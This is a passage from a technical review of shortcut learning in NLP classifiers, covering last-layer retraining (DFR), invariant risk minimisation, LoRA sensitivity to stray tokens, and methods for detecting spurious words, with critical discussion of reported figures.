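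Their clearest evidence comes from images. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On test images with mixed backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The first network could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

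### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the biased training data in the standard way.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Take labelled examples that the encoder has not trained on. Keep all of the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
4. Compute their representations, and rescale each coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (This is a milder form of the whitening that Holstege and colleagues studied, since it leaves correlations between coordinates in place.)
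5. Train a new head on these representations, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many of them to zero. Do this for ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

The balanced data can be small. On MultiNLI, the smallest group in the validation set has 613 sentence pairs, so a balanced subset of the six groups has 3,678 pairs, less than 2% of the size of the training set. But someone has to know which attribute is spurious and label it in those examples.

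Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR with BERT on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, a benchmark whose comments come from the same source as Jigsaw's. The groups in CivilComments combine the toxicity label with mentions of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim".

| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, DFR | Average, standard | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
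| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

For comparison, they cite worst-group accuracies of 77.7% and 69.9% for group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group and needs group labels for all the training data. DFR therefore came within three points of this much more demanding method on one dataset and matched it on the other. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes retraining the last layer as the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness.

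Another of their experiments is closer to Chew and colleagues' experiment with planted words. They removed every toxic comment without an identity term and every non-toxic comment with one, so that the terms predicted the label perfectly. BERT's worst-group accuracy fell to 8.4%. Training a new head on balanced data that included the missing kinds of comment raised it to 66.5%. Although the encoder had been trained without any comments that contradicted the shortcut, its representations still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

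The new head needs examples the encoder was not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the head to comments from the encoder's training data, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 58.0%, compared with 70.1% for held-out comments. They argue that the encoder represents rare examples it has trained on differently from new examples of the same kind, so a head fitted to the training examples works less well on new ones.

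A new head also cannot fully undo some shortcuts. In a digit-recognition task where colour predicted the label perfectly, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, but a network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%. DFR performed worst on composite images that paired an easy digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, the representations contained much less usable information about the vehicle.

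### What standard training teaches the encoder

DFR can also serve as a measuring instrument. If a head trained on balanced data does well, the encoder must have represented the genuine features in a form that a linear head can use. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used it to find out whether group DRO, stopped at its best point, learns better representations than standard training. The table gives worst-group accuracy for BERT. (They grouped CivilComments more coarsely than in the earlier experiment, so those figures are not comparable.)

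| Dataset | Standard | Group DRO | Standard, new head | Group DRO, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Group DRO's 19.4-point lead on CivilComments disappears once both encoders have a new final layer. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO succeeds mainly by weighting features better rather than by learning better features.

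The encoder still matters. With a new head on each, DeBERTa-Large reached 84.8% on the worst group of MultiNLI and the smaller BERT reached 73.8%, a larger difference than retraining BERT's head made. Fine-tuning also mattered a great deal. A head trained on balanced data on top of pretrained BERT, without fine-tuning, scored only 37.4%, barely better than guessing among three labels. Freezing the pretrained encoder, as NFL-F does, would therefore be useless for this task, although it worked on Amazon reviews.

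Fine-tuning strengthened the representation of the spurious attribute too. Izmailov and colleagues trained another head to detect whether a hypothesis contained a negation word, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 69.9% before fine-tuning to 83.6% after. The encoder had learned more about both the task and the shortcut, so which one the classifier relies on depends on the head.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that retraining the final layer helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that training squeezes the representations of each class together and that held-out examples escape this. Group balance explained the results better. When the held-out data had the same mix of groups as the training data, a new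 head did not improve on the old one. The methods that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first classifier got wrong. DFR's success thus depends on information that standard training lacks about the shortcut.

### The comparison with NFL

Chew and colleagues reply that the representations themselves are misaligned, and they test this with DFR. They took RoBERTa encoders fine-tuned on the filtered data and trained new heads on either 5% or all of the unbiased sample. The table shows each method's robust accuracy and the share it closes of the gap between standard fine-tuning and the model trained on unbiased data. For DFR with all the unbiased Amazon data, that share is (88.9 − 53.3)/(95.6 − 53.3), or 84%.

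| Method | Amazon | Gap closed | Jigsaw | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 53.3 | 0% | 50.3 | 0% |
| DFR, 5% of unbiased data | 83.1 | 70% | 75.0 | 77% |
| DFR, all unbiased data | 88.9 | 84% | 78.0 | 87% |
| Best NFL method | 92.9 | 94% | 80.9 | 96% |
| Trained on unbiased data | 95.6 | 100% | 82.2 | 100% |

Most of the loss in robust accuracy evidently came from the final layer. DFR doesn't change the encoder, so "movie" keeps its new neighbours and its high spurious score, yet robust accuracy rises by more than 35 points. This is further evidence that a low spurious score isn't crucial to robustness.

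A word's representation can move close to those of words of praise and still be distinguishable from them. Suppose an encoder represents a review by two numbers. The first is the review's real sentiment plus a contribution from any planted word, +2 for "book" and −2 for "movie". The second is the planted word's contribution alone. A "lackluster book", with a real sentiment of −1, becomes (1, 2), and a "wonderful movie", with a real sentiment of +1, becomes (−1, −2). A final layer that uses only the first number gets both wrong, but one that subtracts the second from the first recovers −1 and +1. This correction would be impossible only if the encoder had lost the second number, leaving "book" indistinguishable from praise. DFR's results suggest that RoBERTa keeps much of this information.

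The remaining gap in error rates favours Chew and colleagues' account. Even when trained on as many unbiased reviews as the encoder had biased ones, the new head misclassified 11.1% of the reviews containing planted words, compared with 4.4% for the model trained entirely on unbiased data. The best NFL method, which limits changes to the encoder, misclassified 7.1% without using any unbiased training data.

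But the head may also cause some of those remaining errors. Chew and colleagues drew their unbiased data at random, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues balanced the groups, so Chew and colleagues' head would have had fewer texts containing a planted word from which to learn to discount it. Chew and colleagues also don't mention the penalty or the averaging used in the original procedure, and DFR might have done better with both. Retraining the head of an NFL-CP model on balanced data would help settle the matter by showing how many errors remain after both the representations and the head have been treated.

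The comparison also depends on the NFL method. The 94% is for NFL-PT and the 96% is for NFL-CP. DFR with all the unbiased data beat both NFL-F and NFL-CO on both datasets, and on Jigsaw it did so with only 5% of that data.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that DFR and NFL are not directly comparable because DFR uses additional data. A developer with a full-sized unbiased dataset would have little use for DFR, because fine-tuning the whole model on those data gives 95.6% on Amazon. The version with 5% of the data is more realistic, since it needs fewer than 2,500 unbiased texts. NFL needs none for training, although it may need some for tuning, such as choosing $\lambda$.

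### Shortcuts in a frozen encoder

Freezing the encoder is the strictest test of Chew and colleagues' claim that any sensible restriction helps. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) froze DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, averaged its token vectors and trained only a linear head, much as in NFL-F. With standard training, the head still relied on shortcuts. In one experiment, its accuracy on a balanced two-label task fell to 11.7% when the shortcut indicated the wrong label.

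Grunenwald and colleagues created shortcuts by three mechanisms, because a word can become correlated with a label for different reasons:

- **Label-generated features.** The label determines the shortcut. The researchers inserted a token associated with one label before common words such as "the" and "of", all through the text.
- **Confounding.** A hidden factor influences both the label and the inserted token, as when one group of writers tends both to use a certain word and to receive a certain label.
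- **Selection bias.** The researchers left the texts alone, but kept mostly those in which an existing feature agreed with the label.

They applied each mechanism to three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions.

Their proposed remedy is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. It requires training data from at least two environments, such as two websites or two periods, in which the shortcut differs in strength. The aim is a single classifier that is optimal in every environment. If a token agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, no single weight on it is ideal for both.

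The practical version adds a penalty to the loss. Let $R^e(w \cdot \Phi)$ be the average loss in environment $e$ when all the scores from the classifier $\Phi$ are multiplied by a number $w$. Training minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d R^e(w \cdot \Phi)}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The derivative is zero if making the classifier slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number $w$ is fixed at 1 and is used only to detect whether the best level of confidence differs between environments.

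A classifier that uses only the token above is right 80% of the time across both environments, so standard training sets the token's score to $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. This is too high for the first environment, where the token is right 70% of the time, and too low for the second, where it is right 90% of the time. The derivatives are 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.139 and 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.139. Their squares add up to 0.038, so with $\lambda = 100$ the penalty is 3.8. A genuine feature that is right 80% of the time in both environments gives the same classification loss, about 0.5 per text, but no penalty. The IRM objective is therefore lower for the genuine feature, while the standard training objective is the same for both.

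The next table gives the test accuracy of two classifier heads, one trained normally and one trained with IRM, when Grunenwald and colleagues reversed the shortcut. Both heads used the same frozen encoder.

| Mechanism | Helpful reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
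| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM improved accuracy in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data with the original shortcut, it lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Since the encoder was identical, the difference comes entirely from the head, and these shortcuts could be removed without changing the encoder.

Freezing an encoder clearly isn't enough to make a classifier robust, but the experiments don't show that it is useless, because Grunenwald and colleagues had no fully fine-tuned model to compare with. Their tests were also harsher than Chew and colleagues'. They changed 20% of the labels at random before inserting the label-generated tokens, which weakened the genuine features. They also reversed the shortcut completely, whereas in some of Chew and colleagues' test texts, the planted word still appeared with its usual label.

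Complete reversal is also the test most favourable to IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues ran a milder test on film reviews. Like Eshuijs and colleagues, they inserted actors' names, linking Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. When a name contradicted the label, IRM with $\lambda = 100$ raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1%, but on the original reviews it lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty ($\lambda = 10$) avoided most of this loss but left the classifier much more sensitive to misleading names. As with NFL, accuracy on ordinary held-out data is a poor guide for choosing the penalty.

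They also used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. The task was to choose between two professions, one held mostly by men and the other mostly by women. They resampled the data so that gender matched the usual pattern in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, then reversed the pattern in the test set. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. It improved accuracy for every pair, though for attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47.1%, still worse than guessing.

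IRM needs environments in which the shortcut varies while the genuine relationship stays the same, but it doesn't need a label on each text for whether the shortcut is present. In these experiments, the researchers used their knowledge of the shortcut to build such environments. If the two environments are equally biased, the penalty cannot separate the shortcut from a genuine feature. Grunenwald and colleagues point to earlier work on MultiNLI, where treating genres as environments brought little benefit, but environments built around a known bias did better.

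### Low-rank adaptation and stray tokens

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, a rank-1 correction has 1,536 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. This restricts what fine-tuning can change, but unlike NFL-CP, LoRA does not directly penalise large changes.

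Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, found that such models can come to depend on a single stray token. They added a date to training texts with one particular label and fine-tuned with a rank of 64. They then put a date in all 25,000 test texts. The model assigned 24,686 of them to the label that had gone with the date in training, whereas a model trained on clean data had assigned 14,003 to it. When they linked the date to the other label instead, 24,488 texts received that one. (The paper is inconsistent about how many training texts contained the date: half according to the main text, all according to a caption.)

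For developers, this is mainly a warning about data cleaning. Leftover web markup, template text and metadata such as dates can be more common under one label, for instance when each label's examples come from different sources. Sekhsaria and colleagues found similar effects with dates, country names and markup tags, and the position of the token made little difference. Before training, developers can compare how often such items occur under each label. They can also add or remove these items in test texts and see whether the predictions change.

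The effect of the rank depended on how much of the text was contaminated. When half the training texts each contained one stray token, the loss of accuracy grew from about 4 points at rank 1 to about 11 at rank 64. The tighter restriction of a low rank therefore helped, as Chew and colleagues would expect. When stray tokens made up 10% of each affected text, the loss instead shrank from about 2.5 points at rank 1 to 1.2 at rank 64. Sekhsaria and colleagues suggest that a larger correction leaves room to learn the genuine features as well. However, the reversal is small, and it is odd that heavy contamination did less damage than light contamination at every rank.

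They conclude that LoRA makes models more likely to learn shortcuts. But their experiments compare different ranks of LoRA, not LoRA with full fine-tuning, and RoBERTa's failures on the filtered reviews show that full fine-tuning has the same weakness. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that restricting the number of trainable parameters does not by itself protect a classifier from shortcuts.

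### Which of two features a classifier learns

Freezing an encoder may also change which shortcuts a classifier uses. Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, examined this using training data in which either of two features could predict the label. In one case, examples with one label were computer code with Spanish text and examples with the other were English prose, so either the language or the presence of code would have separated them perfectly. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and on code with English text, where the two features predict different labels, and found that it had learned to sort by language.

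They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, which included tone, formality, lying and the presence of a planted word. For each pair, they measured how strongly the classifier favoured one feature over the other on the conflicting texts, in log-odds. They found that they could give every feature a single number, its strength $s$, such that

$$\text{preference for } A \text{ over } B \approx s_A - s_B.$$

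The strengths work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. For pairs of features not used to calculate the strengths, they predicted the winning feature 92.4% of the time with full fine-tuning and 96.5% with a linear probe on the frozen model's averaged token vectors.

The two ways of training often favoured different features. The rank correlation between their strengths was 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the probe, strength mostly reflected how far a feature moves the averaged representation. Suppose that switching from English to Spanish shifts it by a vector $a$, and switching from prose to code shifts it by $b$. The two training classes then differ by $a + b$, and a simple probe scores texts along that direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies at $(a - b)/2$, so its score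 is

$$\frac{(a - b) \cdot (a + b)}{2} = \frac{\|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2}{2}.$$

If $a$ has length 3 and $b$ has length 2, the score is 2.5, which is positive, so the probe gives Spanish prose the same label as Spanish code. The feature with the larger shift determines the label, whether or not it is the one the developer intended.

Fine-tuning was much more sensitive to planted words and set phrases than expected from the size of their shifts. These features occupy only a small part of a text, so averaging over all its tokens dilutes them, but fine-tuning can adjust the network's internal layers to pick them out. This could help explain why NFL-F was fairly robust to "movie" and "book", which take up little of a review, while Grunenwald and colleagues' frozen encoder failed badly when tokens were inserted throughout the text. Freezing the encoder may protect somewhat against single words, but much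 less against features that run throughout a text, such as its language or style.

When the researchers described the intended feature in the prompt during training, fine-tuned classifiers usually shifted towards it, while the probe barely changed. The researchers had AI agents run most of these experiments and think at least one of their detailed conclusions is probably wrong, though they are fairly confident of the overall findings.

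Adding training examples in which the two features disagreed, labelled according to the weaker one, counteracted the reliance on the stronger feature in both fine-tuned classifiers and probes. The effect depended on the number of these counterexamples, not their share of the training data.

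## Finding spurious words in ordinary datasets

Chew and colleagues also applied neighbourhood analysis to ordinary datasets. Nobody had planted a shortcut in these texts, so the researchers did not know in advance which words the method should find and relied on human judgement. They used the Amazon reviews and Jigsaw comments without the filtering, and added SST-2, a collection of 67,300 short texts from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

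### Neighbours of naturally biased words

They began with words that earlier studies had already named as spurious: "Spielberg" in film reviews, and "gay" and "black" in online comments. They also examined "Canada", the word that their own detection method ranked highest in Jigsaw. The table gives each word's published bias ratio and some of its neighbours. (The Jigsaw lists from after fine-tuning also contain swear words.)

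| Word | Dataset | Bias ratio | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | SST-2 | 0.92 | spiegel, goldberg, zimmerman, iceberg | exquisite, dedicated, lasting, remarkable |
| gay | Jigsaw | 0.89 | beard, bomb, wood, fruit | lesbians, black, foreigner, upsetting |
| black | Jigsaw | 0.76 | white, brown, silver, green | muslim, intellectual, fools, obnoxious |
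| Canada | Jigsaw | 0.94 | Spain, Australia, Italy, France | hypocrisy, ridiculous, stupid, idiots |

"Canada" is the clearest case. Its neighbours were other places before fine-tuning and mostly insults afterwards, much like those of the planted word "people". The original neighbours of "Spielberg" are mainly similar spellings and other surnames, so they are little help in working out how the encoder represented the name. For "gay" and "black", fine-tuning added the names of other groups to the neighbours as well as insults. "Lesbians" is closer in meaning to "gay" than "beard" is, so part of this change may reflect how people use the words in comments and not just the label.

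These four cases also lack the comparison that made the planted experiment convincing, where training on unbiased reviews left "movie" almost where it was. Chew and colleagues had no unbiased version of the data for the natural cases, and they published neighbour lists without spurious scores. A director whose films had an even mix of good and bad reviews would have been a useful control for "Spielberg".

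The published table doesn't name the label that each bias ratio refers to. The ratios most naturally refer to "positive" for "Spielberg" and "toxic" for the other three words, but this gives a strange result for "Canada". Chew and colleagues had balanced the Jigsaw data, which were originally 92% non-toxic. If 94% of the comments containing "Canada" were toxic after balancing, about 58% would have been toxic before, compared with 8% of all comments. The same calculation gives a more believable 41% for "gay" and 22% for "black". If 0.94 is instead the share of non-toxic comments in the original data, "Canada" has almost no bias, because the share for all comments is 0.92. The label and the number of comments behind each ratio would show which reading is correct.

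### Detection without an unbiased reference

To find previously unknown spurious words, Chew and colleagues calculated the spurious score of every item in RoBERTa's vocabulary and examined the highest-scoring ones. In the planted experiment, the reference model that rated the neighbours had learned from unbiased data. On ordinary datasets, they had to use the fine-tuned classifier, which may be biased, to rate its own neighbours.

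This can hide a bias shared by a group of related words. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat all country names as signs of toxicity. A sound reference model might give "Spain" and "Italy" a 10% chance of being toxic and the insults that replaced them as neighbours 95%, a change of 85 points. The biased classifier might give the country names 80%, which would shrink the change to 15 points. The method works better when a word's original neighbours don't share its bias.

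The score also does not depend on how often a word occurs in the training data, or with which label. Even a word that never occurs there can move. In Jigsaw, the highest-scoring words that annotators accepted as spurious were "Canada", "witches", "sprites", "rites", "pitches", "monkeys", "defeating" and "animals". "Witches" and "pitches" differ by one letter, and "sprites" contains "rites", which suggests that spelling played a part. Chew and colleagues give a bias ratio only for "Canada", so the other seven may not correlate with toxicity. Neither "gay" nor "black" is on the list, although both are among the best-known spurious words in this kind of data.

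### What the annotators judged

Three annotators judged each detected word, and a word counted as spurious if most of them considered it unrelated to the labels. According to Chew, the question named the task and asked whether the word was "causally related to the labels". It gave two examples: "amazing", which is related to positive labels, and "computer", which is unrelated to any label. The instructions contained no sentences from the dataset.

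Precision is the share of detected words that the annotators accepted as spurious:

| Words judged | SST-2 | Jigsaw | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Top 50 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

On SST-2, the annotators accepted 6 of the top 10 words and 10 of the top 20. The figure of 0.53 for the top 50 is a little odd, because 26 words would give 0.52 and 27 would give 0.54. The 0.43 for Jigsaw has the same problem. The number of words or the way of counting votes must have differed slightly from the description.

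About half of the detected words were therefore false alarms by the annotators' standard. This is unsurprising, since genuine words can also change neighbours. For example, if training moves "flawed" from neutral neighbours to words of complaint, the word gets a high score even though the change is correct.

### Matching similar sentences

Wang and Culotta treated detection as a causal problem and asked whether replacing one word with another would change a sentence's label. They could not run that experiment on thousands of sentences, so they looked for pairs of existing sentences that approximated it.

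Their method starts with a simple classifier that gives every word a weight, and keeps the few hundred words with the largest weights. For each sentence containing such a word, it removes the word and represents up to five words on either side with BERT. It then searches the dataset for the most similar context around some other word. If $y_s$ is the label of the original sentence (1 or −1) and $y_{s^*}$ the label of its match, the estimated treatment effect of word $w$ over its $N$ sentences is

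$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} (y_s - y_{s^*}).$$

In one pair from the film reviews, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" has a positive label and "it's rare to see a movie that" has a negative one, so the pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". In another pair, sentences about the direction of "spielberg" and "kevin" are both positive, so the pair adds 0. If "refreshing" had four matches with differences of 2, 2, 0 and 2, its effect would be 1.5. A name with differences of 0, 0, 2 and 0 would have an effect of 0.5.

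Many words have no close match in a small dataset, which makes their estimated treatment effects unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore gave a second classifier the treatment effect along with other features, such as how similar the matched contexts were. They trained it on words that people had labelled spurious or genuine, usually 100 to 300 per dataset. Words with close matches were more likely to be genuine. In the classifier for film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a weight of 1.3 and the treatment effect had a weight of 0.8.

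The measure of success was the probability that the word classifier ranks a random spurious word above a random genuine one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.776 for film reviews, 0.657 for reviews of Kindle books, 0.823 for toxic comments and 0.686 for toxic tweets. When trained on one dataset and applied to another with the same kind of task, it scored between 0.699 and 0.744, so a developer may be able to reuse labelled words from a related dataset.

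Wang and Culotta also tested whether removing the detected words helped. On sentences where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, deleting words in order of their predicted spuriousness improved results by up to 20% on film reviews and 30% on Kindle reviews. Results fell by about 20% on sentences where the spurious word pointed to the right label. One would expect this pattern if the classifier had used the deleted words as shortcuts.

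### Comparing datasets

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, avoided labelled words by using a second dataset for the same task. They reasoned that "great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films. Their method has three steps:

1. **Find the important words.** A fine-tuned BERT classifier processes the dataset. A word's importance depends on how much attention the marker that feeds the classification head gives it, and on how confident the prediction is. A penalty lowers the importance of rare words.
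2. **Compare datasets.** The same classifier processes a second dataset. The method rescales the importance of each word to between 0 and 1 on both, and subtracts one from the other. A word with importance 0.9 for films and 0.2 for restaurants gets a difference of 0.7 and becomes a suspect.
3. **Substitute synonyms.** Some genuine words, such as "delicious", also matter in only one domain. The method replaces each suspect with words of similar meaning and discards it if accuracy barely changes. "Bread" stayed on the list for kitchen products, for example. Changing it to "loaf" turned a correct negative prediction into a positive one.

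To judge the results, Wang and colleagues recruited three workers per word through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The table shows precision for the top 50 words after each step.

| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After substituting synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

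On SST-2, the second dataset only raised the number of accepted words from 1 to 2. Most of the improvement came from the synonyms. For kitchen products, comparing with electronics was enough, and the accepted words were mostly brands and product names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex".

A second dataset exposes only biases that it doesn't share. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that datasets made with the same annotation procedure tend to have the same artefacts. SNLI and MultiNLI both link "never" with contradiction, so comparing them would make the word look genuine.

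Wang and colleagues also masked the accepted words during training. This raised the SST-2 score of a classifier trained on kitchen reviews from 71.5% to 72.8%, but most of the other transfers between datasets changed by less than a point. When the task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, masking cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9. This is probably not an improvement in fairness, because the gap shrank mainly through a drop in accuracy for women from 99.5% to 92.4%.

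### What each detector needs

| | Chew and colleagues | Wang and Culotta | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words examined | Whole vocabulary | Words with large weights | Words with high attention |
| Labelled words | None | About 100–300 | None |
| Second dataset | No | Only to reuse labelled words | Yes |
| Other resources | Encoder from before fine-tuning | BERT, to match contexts | Lists of synonyms |

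Chew and colleagues' method clearly needs the least. They argue that this makes it more practical, since its precision is similar to that of Wang and colleagues' method, which scores 0.40, 0.35 and 0.32 for the top 10, 20 and 50 words on SST-2. Chew and colleagues even report higher precision. However, they took Wang and colleagues' figures from the earlier paper, in which different annotators had answered a different question. Wang and colleagues showed their annotators several sentences containing the word and asked whether it determined the sentiment in most of them. Seeing "bottom" in "the bottom of the barrel", for example, could easily change an annotator's answer.

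SST-2 was also the dataset on which Wang and colleagues' method did worst. Chew and colleagues leave out its results for Yelp, where precision was 0.60, 0.50 and 0.56, and for kitchen products, where it was 1.00 throughout. Their own Amazon data cover many kinds of product, so the kitchen results would not be a fairer comparison. A proper comparison would require the same annotators to judge both methods' lists for the same dataset without knowing which method produced each word.

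### The missing baseline

A random list of words might have scored higher than any of these lists on Chew and colleagues' test. Most words have nothing to do with sentiment, and every word that annotators judge unrelated to sentiment counts as a success. Wang and Culotta used a sentiment lexicon of 7,802 words (2,724 positive and 5,078 negative). Even if each were a separate item in RoBERTa's vocabulary of 50,265, about 84% of the vocabulary would lie outside the lexicon. Annotators would probably call most of those items unrelated to sentiment, which would give a random list a precision of roughly 0.84.

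This estimate is rough because lexicons miss words that matter in particular domains. Wang and Culotta mention "typo", which is a complaint in a review of a Kindle book. But the lexicon would have to miss more than 15,000 items for a random list to fall to 0.53.

The spurious score can still be useful even though its precision is below that of a random list. Words that move towards praise or complaint are more likely than average to express sentiment themselves, so any method that selects words by this movement will also pick up genuine ones. The problem with the baseline is that the test covers only half of the definition of a spurious token. Annotators can judge that "default" doesn't cause a positive review, but not whether it correlates with one in the data or whether the classifier uses it.

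Words that already correlate strongly with a label make a fairer baseline. Of the 264 such words that Wang and Culotta labelled in film reviews, 90 (34%) were spurious. Chew and colleagues' 53% on SST-2 would be a moderate improvement on that, if the two sets of annotators applied similar standards. Wang and colleagues reported precision after every step, so their experiment includes its own baseline. Only 1 of the 50 most important words was spurious at first, so finding 16 in the final 50 is a gain. Even so, a word can correlate with a label without affecting the predictions, as Ravuru and Srivastava found for all five word features they could test on SST-2.

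A later detector has the kind of control that Chew and colleagues lack. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) trained a classification head on a frozen encoder and compared the head's weights for each label with the representations of words and phrases from the training data. They used a language model to remove phrases related to the labels themselves, then kept the remaining phrases that were much closer to one label's weights than to the other's. For offensive comments, these included "hypocrisy" and "troll", which many people would consider genuine signs of an offensive comment.

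They then tested whether the list was useful. They removed from CivilComments every comment that contradicted the spurious correlation, and trained a new head with a penalty for being closer to a listed phrase under one label than under the other. Worst-group accuracy rose from 18.6% to 31.3%. Random phrases that had passed the same filter raised it to only 19.1%, so the gain came from the choice of phrases. An accuracy of 31.3% is still worse than guessing between two labels, but this kind of comparison is a far better test of a detector than asking annotators for their opinions of its words.

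### Missed words

Precision also doesn't measure how many spurious words a method misses. Chew and colleagues didn't report recall, the share of spurious words that a method finds. Recall is difficult to measure in ordinary data because nobody has a full list of the spurious words, but their planted words would have provided a partial answer. "Movie" scored 67.4, but they don't report its rank among the 50,265 items.

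Wang and colleagues did measure recall in the task with surgeons and physicians. Earlier researchers had made the data more biased by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians, and had listed the gendered words that a fair classifier should ignore. Of the 12 words on the list, the method placed 6 in its top 10 and 9 in its top 50. This is a good result, but words such as "she" and "his" are common in biographies and strongly correlated with profession in this dataset. Rarer or weaker shortcuts would be harder to find.

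### Words that depend on context

Annotators accepted "not" as a spurious word in SST-2, which is reasonable because the word on its own is neither praise nor complaint. But a classifier that ignored it could not tell "good" from "not good". Chew and colleagues suggest that developers might mask detected words, and masking "not" would clearly do harm.

Joshi and colleagues class such words as necessary but not sufficient, and they tested what happens when a model loses a feature of this kind. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and gradually removed information about one feature from its representations. Accuracy hardly changed when the feature was a planted punctuation mark, but it fell substantially on the hardest group of examples when the feature was word overlap between the two sentences, because the model needed that information in combination with other features.

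Other accepted words are also doubtful, though less so. "Average" is usually a criticism in a product review, "problem" often is, and "animals" can be an insult when it refers to people. A yes-or-no question about an isolated word cannot capture these differences. It would be more useful to ask whether replacing the word in a given sentence should change the label.

### Patterns beyond single words

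All three detectors look for shortcuts that are individual words, but several of the best-known shortcuts are not. For example, a classifier that relies on word overlap will wrongly predict that "The actor paid the doctor" entails "The doctor paid the actor" because the two sentences contain the same words. A list of words cannot reveal this error because no individual word causes it.

Even some shortcuts that involve particular words are hard to find by examining one word at a time. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words in CivilComments by their association with the labels, the top ten were all insults. They then had a language model propose patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text matches, and kept the patterns that passed statistical tests. Six of the final ten patterns contained names of groups, and together these six covered six of the eight identities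 in the benchmark. A pattern can combine several related names that would each rank too low to be found alone.

Such programs can also count words or formatting marks. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to RewardBench2, a collection of language model answers, some marked as better than others. In one part of it, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. The method cannot find patterns in topic or style, because a short program cannot check for them reliably. In the fake news corpus that Verma audited, a word detector could have found "Reuters" but not the agency's house style.

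## Looking at the nearest training examples

The other form of neighbourhood analysis finds the training texts whose representations are most similar to that of a test text, then examines their contents and labels. Reading whole texts may reveal shortcuts that a list of words misses. Chew and colleagues compared single words before and after fine-tuning, whereas this method needs only the finished classifier and its training data. The two main studies of it in text classification used models that are now old. The 2018 study used small networks that predate BERT, and the 2020 study used BERT and RoBERTa.

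### Conformity

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, adapted a method for image classifiers called deep k-nearest neighbours. It leaves training as it is and changes only how the network makes predictions:

1. Run every training text through the trained network, and store its representation at each layer together with the label that the network predicts.
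2. Run the test text through the network, and find its 75 nearest training texts at each layer.
3. Choose the label from these neighbours instead of using the classification head.

The conformity score is the share of a text's neighbours that have the predicted label. It counts neighbours at several layers, so a text scores highly only if most of its neighbours at each layer have that label.

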